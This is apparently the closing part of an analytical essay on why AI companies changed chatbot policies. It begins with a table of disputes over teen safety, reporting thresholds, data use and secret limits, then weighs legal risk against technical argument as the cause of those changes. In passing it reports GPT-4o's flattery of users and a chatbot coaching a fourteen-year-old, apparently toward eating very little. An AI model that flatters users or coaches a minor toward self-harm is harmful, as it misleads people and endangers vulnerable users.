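| Teen safety at OpenAI | Rules and features for minors | Situation, law, reading | About five weeks | Error rates for age prediction |
| Tumbler Ridge | Threshold for telling police | Situation, law | Sixteen days, or none if the change came earlier | A binding duty to report |
| ICO supervision | Use of personal data | Law, engineering | Up to two years | Full compliance in training |
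| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | A safeguard and its secrecy | Reading, engineering | Within two days | An end to the restriction |
| Cruelty towards Claude | Usage policy | Moral argument | No concession | Repeal |

Legal or commercial risk to the company explains these results better than technical argument does. The two protests over GPT-4o come closest to a controlled comparison. Users made similar arguments both times, but in August 2025 OpenAI risked annoying many paying customers, and by February 2026 few people still chose the model. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had improved its newer models in the meantime and faced lawsuits over GPT-4o's behavior.

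Technical knowledge mattered more for finding and fixing the problems than for persuading the company to change. OpenAI's engineers had to trace the flattery to its source, and the company brought in mental health and law enforcement experts to refine its referral criteria. But an ordinary user or a minister could make the complaints that prompted this work.

Companies rarely say that exposure made them change a rule. Meta blamed an error, and Anthropic blamed a bad trade-off. O'Leary, who spoke of hearing Canadians "loud and clear," and Character.AI, which mentioned regulators, came close to admitting political pressure. Stated reasons are weak evidence either way, because a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to write that the lawsuits made it change a rule.

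How burdensome a concession was for the company may explain nearly as much. Meta deleted some paragraphs, OpenAI switched an old model back on, and Anthropic added a notice. Companies resisted more burdensome demands, such as releasing internal standards or dropping a restriction altogether. The teen protections are an exception, because they took substantial engineering work and made the product less convenient for some adults, but the legal risk in that case was unusually high. Eight disputes are too few to separate the two explanations, especially since all eight were prominent enough to attract reporters. Including complaints that companies ignored in private would lower the success rate, but outsiders can't count them.

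Pressing a company to change a rule can also make it harder for outsiders to learn how the old rule failed, because a company that expects to be in court has reason to guard its records. OpenAI initially refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat logs, and the province got them only by suing, according to CIVICUS Lens.

If the chatbot that coached the fourteen-year-old was ChatGPT, her mother could start by asking OpenAI for a modest change to its parental controls. They already alert parents when the system detects signs of acute distress, and OpenAI could extend the alerts to repeated questions about eating very little. She could test the change from a linked account. She would probably get further if a reporter asked OpenAI about it and, with her daughter's consent, included the transcript.
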